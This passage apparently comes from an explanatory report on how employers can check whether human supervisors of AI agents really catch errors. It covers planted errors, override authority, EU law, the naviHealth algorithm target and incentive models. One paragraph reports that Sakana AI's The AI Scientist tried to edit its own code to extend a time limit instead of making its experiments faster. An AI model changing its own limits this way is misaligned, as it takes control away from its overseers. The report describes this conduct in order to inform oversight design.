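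A log of opened evidence can therefore identify supervisors who skip steps, but not those who open the evidence without paying attention to it. Bahner and colleagues found that the second group was smaller, at about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

Time spent on each reading was more informative, but only when something was wrong. In the experiment with 42 aided students, those who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. When the aid was right, the two groups spent about the same time per reading. An employer who compared their average time on screen over an ordinary month would probably have learned nothing about who would miss the error. Time is a useful measure only if the employer knows which cases contain errors, and planting errors is one way to know.

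Counting clicks would be misleading too. As these students gained experience, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but kept opening about 93.5% of those that were necessary. A falling click count would have made them look careless when they had mostly become more efficient. They did, however, cut corners on the most laborious checks, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for those that also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. Recording whether a coding agent's supervisor ran a relevant test would probably be more useful than counting the files they opened.

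An employer could also ask supervisors what the evidence showed. For example, a supervisor who approves a refund might have to enter the purchase date. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers' questions identified four of the five who had opened everything but still missed the error. The questions would also have wrongly flagged four of the 77 who caught it. Asking after every case would be tedious, but a few random questions a day might be enough.

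None of these students earned anything for opening more readings. If an employer rewarded supervisors for opening documents, they could click through all the evidence in a few seconds, and the number opened would be a much weaker measure of their attention.

It is also harder to say what a supervisor of an AI agent should open. The simulator had nine possible faults, and the researchers could list the readings and tests needed to diagnose each one. An agent that edits code or negotiates with suppliers can go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

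### Ten months of answering for results or methods

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied accountability over a much longer period, in work that involved no AI agents. They randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, for how they worked, or for both equally. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts as the news changed.

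Everyone received the same training in good forecasting methods. Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many news stories they opened. The other half came from how other forecasters rated each person's written reasoning. The researchers had chosen activities that predicted accuracy in earlier years of the tournament.

The table shows the error in each group's average forecast, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The last column shows the share of times that reading a participant's reasoning led someone else to change a forecast.

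| What people answered for | Forecast error | Readers who changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and methods | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Methods | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for results did best, and their lead over those held accountable for methods grew during the tournament. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller than the differences between group averages. Individuals held accountable for both results and methods were about as accurate as those held accountable only for results.

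A separate group that answered without pay had a much larger error, 0.411. But the researchers had recruited its members differently and had not trained them, so the comparison isn't fair.

These results complicate the case for process metrics. In every group, people who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, yet the group held accountable only for its methods was the least accurate. Gaming probably doesn't explain much of this, because participants didn't know exactly which activities counted. Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable for following good practice stick to it too closely and are slower to adapt.

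Answering for methods did have the advantage of producing more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group the writer was in. Supervisors who have to explain their decisions might similarly help colleagues recognise a new kind of agent error.

The people held accountable for results also had much better feedback than most supervisors of AI agents. They received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, and every question had a clear answer. Chang and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold where people have fewer opportunities to learn. A forecaster who stopped trying would also have done worse, whereas a supervisor with a reliable agent can get nearly perfect results without checking its work.

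The tournament is therefore weak evidence for judging supervisors by what happens after they approve an agent's real actions. It better supports judging them by planted errors, which can provide feedback much more often. If errors were planted in 2% of 500 daily actions, a supervisor could get ten test results a day, about as many as a forecaster in the tournament received in three months.

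## Can supervisors really override the AI, and what happens when overrides are counted?

Planted errors and records of checking can show whether a supervisor notices that an agent is wrong. But noticing an error does little good unless the supervisor can stop the agent and is willing to. A supervisor with a reject button may lack the time or information to use it, or may expect trouble for using it. An employer can ease or worsen these problems by counting how often supervisors overrule the AI. Most of the evidence comes from tools that predict or recommend, not from AI agents that act on their own.

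### What a supervisor needs besides a stop button

A supervisor has formal authority if the company's rules allow them to reject or stop what the AI does. They have usable authority if they can do so on an ordinary working day, which requires time to check the AI's work, information that would reveal a problem, and confidence that disagreeing won't count against them.

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

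In a study of a biology laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher could check the data quickly by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate. But one common programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so a supervisor with full authority to stop the analysis would see no reason to.

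A limit set in advance can also fail if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide beforehand who can halt an agent, withdraw its login credentials, demand a rerun, or contest an output before anyone relies on it. They also want organisations to give this work its own time, training and staff. Otherwise, they warn, the people involved may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

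Even a supervisor with enough time and information may hesitate to reject an action if doing so is a nuisance. Suppose each rejection takes ten minutes to explain and sort out. Supervisor B from the invented example, who rejected 13 of 500 actions, would spend more than two hours a day on this, while Supervisor A, who approved everything, would spend none. On a dashboard that counts interventions as friction, B would also appear to be causing the problems.

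### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the authority of people who oversee AI. They cover only systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. They will often not cover an agent that edits code or answers customers.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that builds the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

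According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Companies don't have to comply with either article yet. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amendment, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers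 of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

Neither article mentions review times, quotas, bonuses or appraisals. One could argue that a person who has 15 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", or that a person who is punished for overriding the system lacks authority. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources and activities, which an employer would no doubt say includes setting targets. The amended law has the European Commission write guidelines on applying both articles, which could settle the question.

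*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes how the law divides responsibility, arguing that its focus on providers keeps it from adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Skitka's experiments suggest that such a duty might achieve little even if enforced, since reminders to verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors.

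Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to some of these decisions. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

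In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The GDPR doesn't mention targets or pay for reviewers either, but a rejected applicant could use an employer's target for agreeing with the AI as evidence that no person really made the decision. The GDPR is therefore the more promising way to challenge such a target, though it protects the applicant and not the reviewer.

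### A target for staying close to the algorithm

naviHealth, an American health company that was part of UnitedHealth Group, set a target of this kind. It managed rehabilitation care for patients with private Medicare plans who had left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need care by comparing them with earlier patients. nH Predict was a prediction tool, not an AI agent.

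In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023) of the health news site STAT reported on internal documents. In 2022, managers told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 they narrowed the target to 1%. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

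For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target is a little less strict if managers apply it to a whole caseload. If a case manager has 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 20 days, the total is 1,000 days and the allowance is ten days. One patient with an infection who needs 11 extra days would exceed it, unless another patient went home early.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide to help tell families and care providers what a patient might need, and that staff decided coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not the tool. This may be formally true, since a doctor had to issue any denial. But a case manager who has to stay within 1% of a prediction has little freedom to tell the doctor that it is wrong.

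The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed denials, but that those who did won more than 90% of the time. The 90% figure suggests that many of the contested denials were wrong, but it isn't an error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

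In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether they had done so, and this would not require rewriting Medicare's rules. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced the doctors.

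A target like naviHealth's can't measure oversight, because an employee who never disagrees with the algorithm gets a perfect score. It can also give a sensible person reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. Holstein and colleagues' model, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own, helps show by how much. Their model has no penalty for disagreeing, but it is easy to add one. The expected payoffs from accepting the AI's answer and from using one's own are then

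$$P_{AI}(\gamma+\beta)-\beta \quad \text{and} \quad P_H(\gamma+\beta)-\beta-\lambda-k.$$

As before, $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\gamma$ is the reward for being right, $\beta$ is the penalty for being wrong, and $\lambda$ is the cost of the effort. The new term $k$ is the expected cost of disagreeing, such as a worse appraisal. Comparing the two payoffs, the person accepts the AI's answer if

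$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda+k}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, a person with $5 at stake and an effort cost of 50 cents used their own answer only if it was more than 10 percentage points likelier to be right. If disagreeing also costs $1, the gap has to be more than 30 points. A person who would be right 85% of the time would then follow an AI that is right only 60% of the time.

### When rejecting the AI's answer means correcting it

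Employers can discourage overrides without meaning to by asking people who reject an AI's answer to supply the right one, which makes rejecting more work than accepting. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online.

The participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, such as a company's direct emissions for 2020, and they had to say whether it was correct. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and included realistic errors, such as a number from the wrong year. Only half of the participants had to enter the correct value when they called a figure wrong.

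Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures overall. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the two groups were about equally accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants. Requiring a correction therefore had a clearer effect on the type of mistakes people made than on the number.

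Whether this trade is good or bad for an employer depends on the consequences of the errors. It hardly matters if a missed error means a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and a false rejection wastes someone's time. But if a missed error means that an agent deletes customer records, the employer has made oversight worse to avoid the work of finding the right answer.

The experiment also shows why the share of wrong figures matters. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. That mix favoured participants who were sceptical of AI, because they rejected more figures, including more correct ones. If only 2% of the figures had been wrong, rejecting figures as readily could easily have made them less accurate than people who trusted the AI.

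Some of the false rejections came from confusion rather than excessive caution. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure in one table, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. People also caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. The authority to reject an answer is of little help to supervisors who can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

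The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, much like the other accuracy bonuses for people who check AI answers. It may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach, and some people probably couldn't have done better however hard they tried.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group rejects. The first group then does the same amount of work whichever way it decides. A company could apply this to AI agents by letting a supervisor block an action with one click, then sending it to a colleague to repair. This takes more staff time, and the colleague has to learn about the case from scratch, so it makes most sense for actions that could do serious harm.

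The experiment lasted only ten tables, and the participants were not experts. The extra work of correcting errors might discourage people more over months. It might discourage professionals less, particularly if correcting errors is the part of the job they enjoy.

### Paying people to use their own judgment

An employer who is worried about too few overrides could pay for them. Holstein and colleagues' image experiment did something close to this with its bonuses for correct answers that people worked out themselves. With a bonus $\theta$ and no penalty for disagreeing, their rule says that a person accepts the AI's answer if

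$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H-\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$ exactly offsets the person's effort, so they follow whichever answer is more likely to be right. A larger bonus pays people to ignore an AI even when it is better than they are.

The table applies this rule to the experiment's pay schemes, on the assumption that a person is right half the time and that the effort of working out an answer is as bad for them as losing 1 penny. The 2-pence bonus is an invented example, and the other amounts are from the experiment.

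| Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for working it out | Accept the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6p | none | 33% |
| 3p | 2p (invented) | 50% |
| 3p | 3p on every image | 67% |
| 3p | 6p where the AI was unsure | never |
| 3p | none where the AI was confident | 17% |

Without a bonus, this person should follow an AI that is right 40% of the time, although their own answer is better. A bonus of 3 pence on every image is too large, because they should then ignore an AI that is right 60% of the time and has the better answer. The ideal bonus is somewhere in between. To find it, an employer would need to know how much effort each case takes.

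Holstein and colleagues had to guess this too. They chose 3 pence by assuming that a person would need 20 seconds to classify an image, and so would finish only 15 in the five minutes allowed. People offered the bonus on every image got through about 27, or one every 11 seconds, and chose to solve 87% of them themselves. At that speed, a bonus of about a third of a penny would have been enough by the researchers' formula. Many people worked quickly because they were re-entering the AI's answer, so the true figure is uncertain, but 3 pence was probably too much.

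Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer far less often, but most of the answers they stopped accepting were ones they should have accepted.

| Share of images where people accepted the AI's answer | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tends to be better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People tend to be better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

Without a bonus, people already rejected the AI's help on most of the images where they were likely to beat it. The bonus on every image cut acceptance by 44 percentage points where the AI was better and by only 7 where people were better. An employer who tracked the overall override rate would have seen what looked like a large gain in independence, but most of the extra overrides were on images where the AI was better.

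Much of the independence was also fake, because people often collected the bonus by submitting the AI's answer. Targeting the bonus only partly fixed this. When people with the targeted bonus chose to solve an image, their answer matched the AI's 31.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as without a bonus. One participant said that if the AI supported an answer they were already fairly sure of, they would "take the additional bonus payment".

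It is less clear what the bonuses did to accuracy, which changed by only about one percentage point in either direction. Holstein and colleagues report that both changes were highly significant. For the targeted bonus, they give an effect of 0.09 standard deviations and a $t$ statistic of 5.04, where anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. But with $n$ people in each group, an ordinary test gives

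$$t \approx d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} = 0.09 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 0.5.$$

The difference probably comes from how the researchers weighted their data. They gave more weight to people who had classified more images, which is reasonable, but a typical weight was around 100. If the test treated each weight as a number of people, it would have counted 60 participants as about 6,500 and produced a $t$ of about 5. The same problem affects the apparent harm from the bonus on every image, whose $t$ falls from 6.0 to about 0.6. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the targeted bonus made people more accurate or that the bonus on every image made them less accurate.

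The drop in acceptance, by contrast, was so large that an ordinary test still gives a $t$ of more than 7 for each bonus. The targeted bonus's larger gain, on images where people tend to beat the AI, has a $t$ of only about 1.4, though a bigger experiment might well confirm it.

People who could earn the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer images, about 23.6 in five minutes compared with 25.4 without a bonus. They were slightly more accurate (65.3% compared with 64.3%) but gave fewer correct answers, roughly 15.4 instead of 16.3. The small gain in accuracy may not justify the lost output unless mistakes have serious consequences.

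### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

An employer should want more overrides only if people override in the right cases. Two workplace studies of this had opposite results, though both involved older prediction tools rather than AI agents.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover in these jobs was high, and new employees stayed about 15% longer after a company introduced the test.

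Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available ended up with employees who left sooner. If these managers had noticed something that the test had missed, their recruits should have done at least as well as those of managers who followed the ratings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li also found that green applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

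The researchers found no sign that the people hired as exceptions were more productive. The managers may still have cared about something other than how long people stayed, but more likely they had too much confidence in their own impressions or favoured certain applicants. Rewarding these managers for independent judgment would have encouraged worse hiring.

The child-welfare study took place in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool estimates each child's risk and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown.

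The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against its recommendation. They often seem to have recognized that a score didn't fit from other evidence, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. If a rule had forced them to follow the score, the tool's mistakes would have directly affected decisions about children.

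De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated. They can't show that each override was the right decision for the child, because even a properly calculated score is only an estimate. But the staff disagreed more with the faulty scores, so they probably noticed something relevant.

The hotline staff could use information about each case that exposed the tool's mistakes. The hiring managers mostly had impressions from applications and interviews, which may not predict well who will stay in a job. Supervisors of AI agents could resemble either group. A supervisor who can see that a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment has a good reason to stop the agent, but one who just finds the agent's plan odd may be wrong more often than the agent is.

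### Can an employer learn anything from the override rate?

An override rate includes both the errors a supervisor caught and the good actions they blocked. It also depends on how often the agent is wrong. The table compares supervisor B with an invented supervisor C, who overrides just as often but has little idea which actions are wrong. The last column shows how B would do with the same ability if the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%.

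| | Supervisor B | Supervisor C | B with a better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions out of 500 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 1 | 0.8 on average |
| False rejections | 5 | 12 | 5.1 on average |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 62% | 8% | 14% |

The override rate can't distinguish B from C. An employer could tell them apart by checking what share of each person's overrides were right, but B's share falls from 62% to 14% when the agent improves, even though B is as good at the job as before. A manager who compared B's results from one year to the next might wrongly conclude that B had become careless or stubborn.

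A target makes the rate even less informative. If the employer requires supervisors to override at least 2.6% of actions to prove they are paying attention, a supervisor can meet the target by rejecting 13 actions at random. This would catch an error only about one day in four and block about 13 good actions every day. If the employer instead sets a maximum of 1%, B can reject only five actions and has to approve at least three that B knows are wrong.

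The override rate is more useful as a reason to look closer. If an employer assigns actions to supervisors at random, each supervisor should see about the same number of errors over a few weeks. A supervisor who overrides nothing while colleagues override 2% or 3% may have stopped checking, or the colleagues may be rejecting good actions. To find out, someone has to recheck a sample of each supervisor's decisions, including approvals. A sudden drop in everyone's rate after the employer introduces a speed target also deserves attention, if the agent hasn't changed too.

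Ideally, whoever rechecks the sample should not know what the supervisor decided. Otherwise, they may give approvals the benefit of the doubt, because approval looks normal when 97% of actions go through. The employer can then use the rechecked sample to estimate the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately, which the override rate alone doesn't allow.

An employer can also make approving and rejecting more equal in effort and risk. Many companies would naturally require a written reason only when a supervisor overrides the AI, because overrides are unusual. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals would remove some of the advantage of agreeing. Employers should not penalize a supervisor who had good grounds for stopping an action that later turns out to have been fine. Otherwise, the next supervisor with a similar doubt has a good reason to approve the action.
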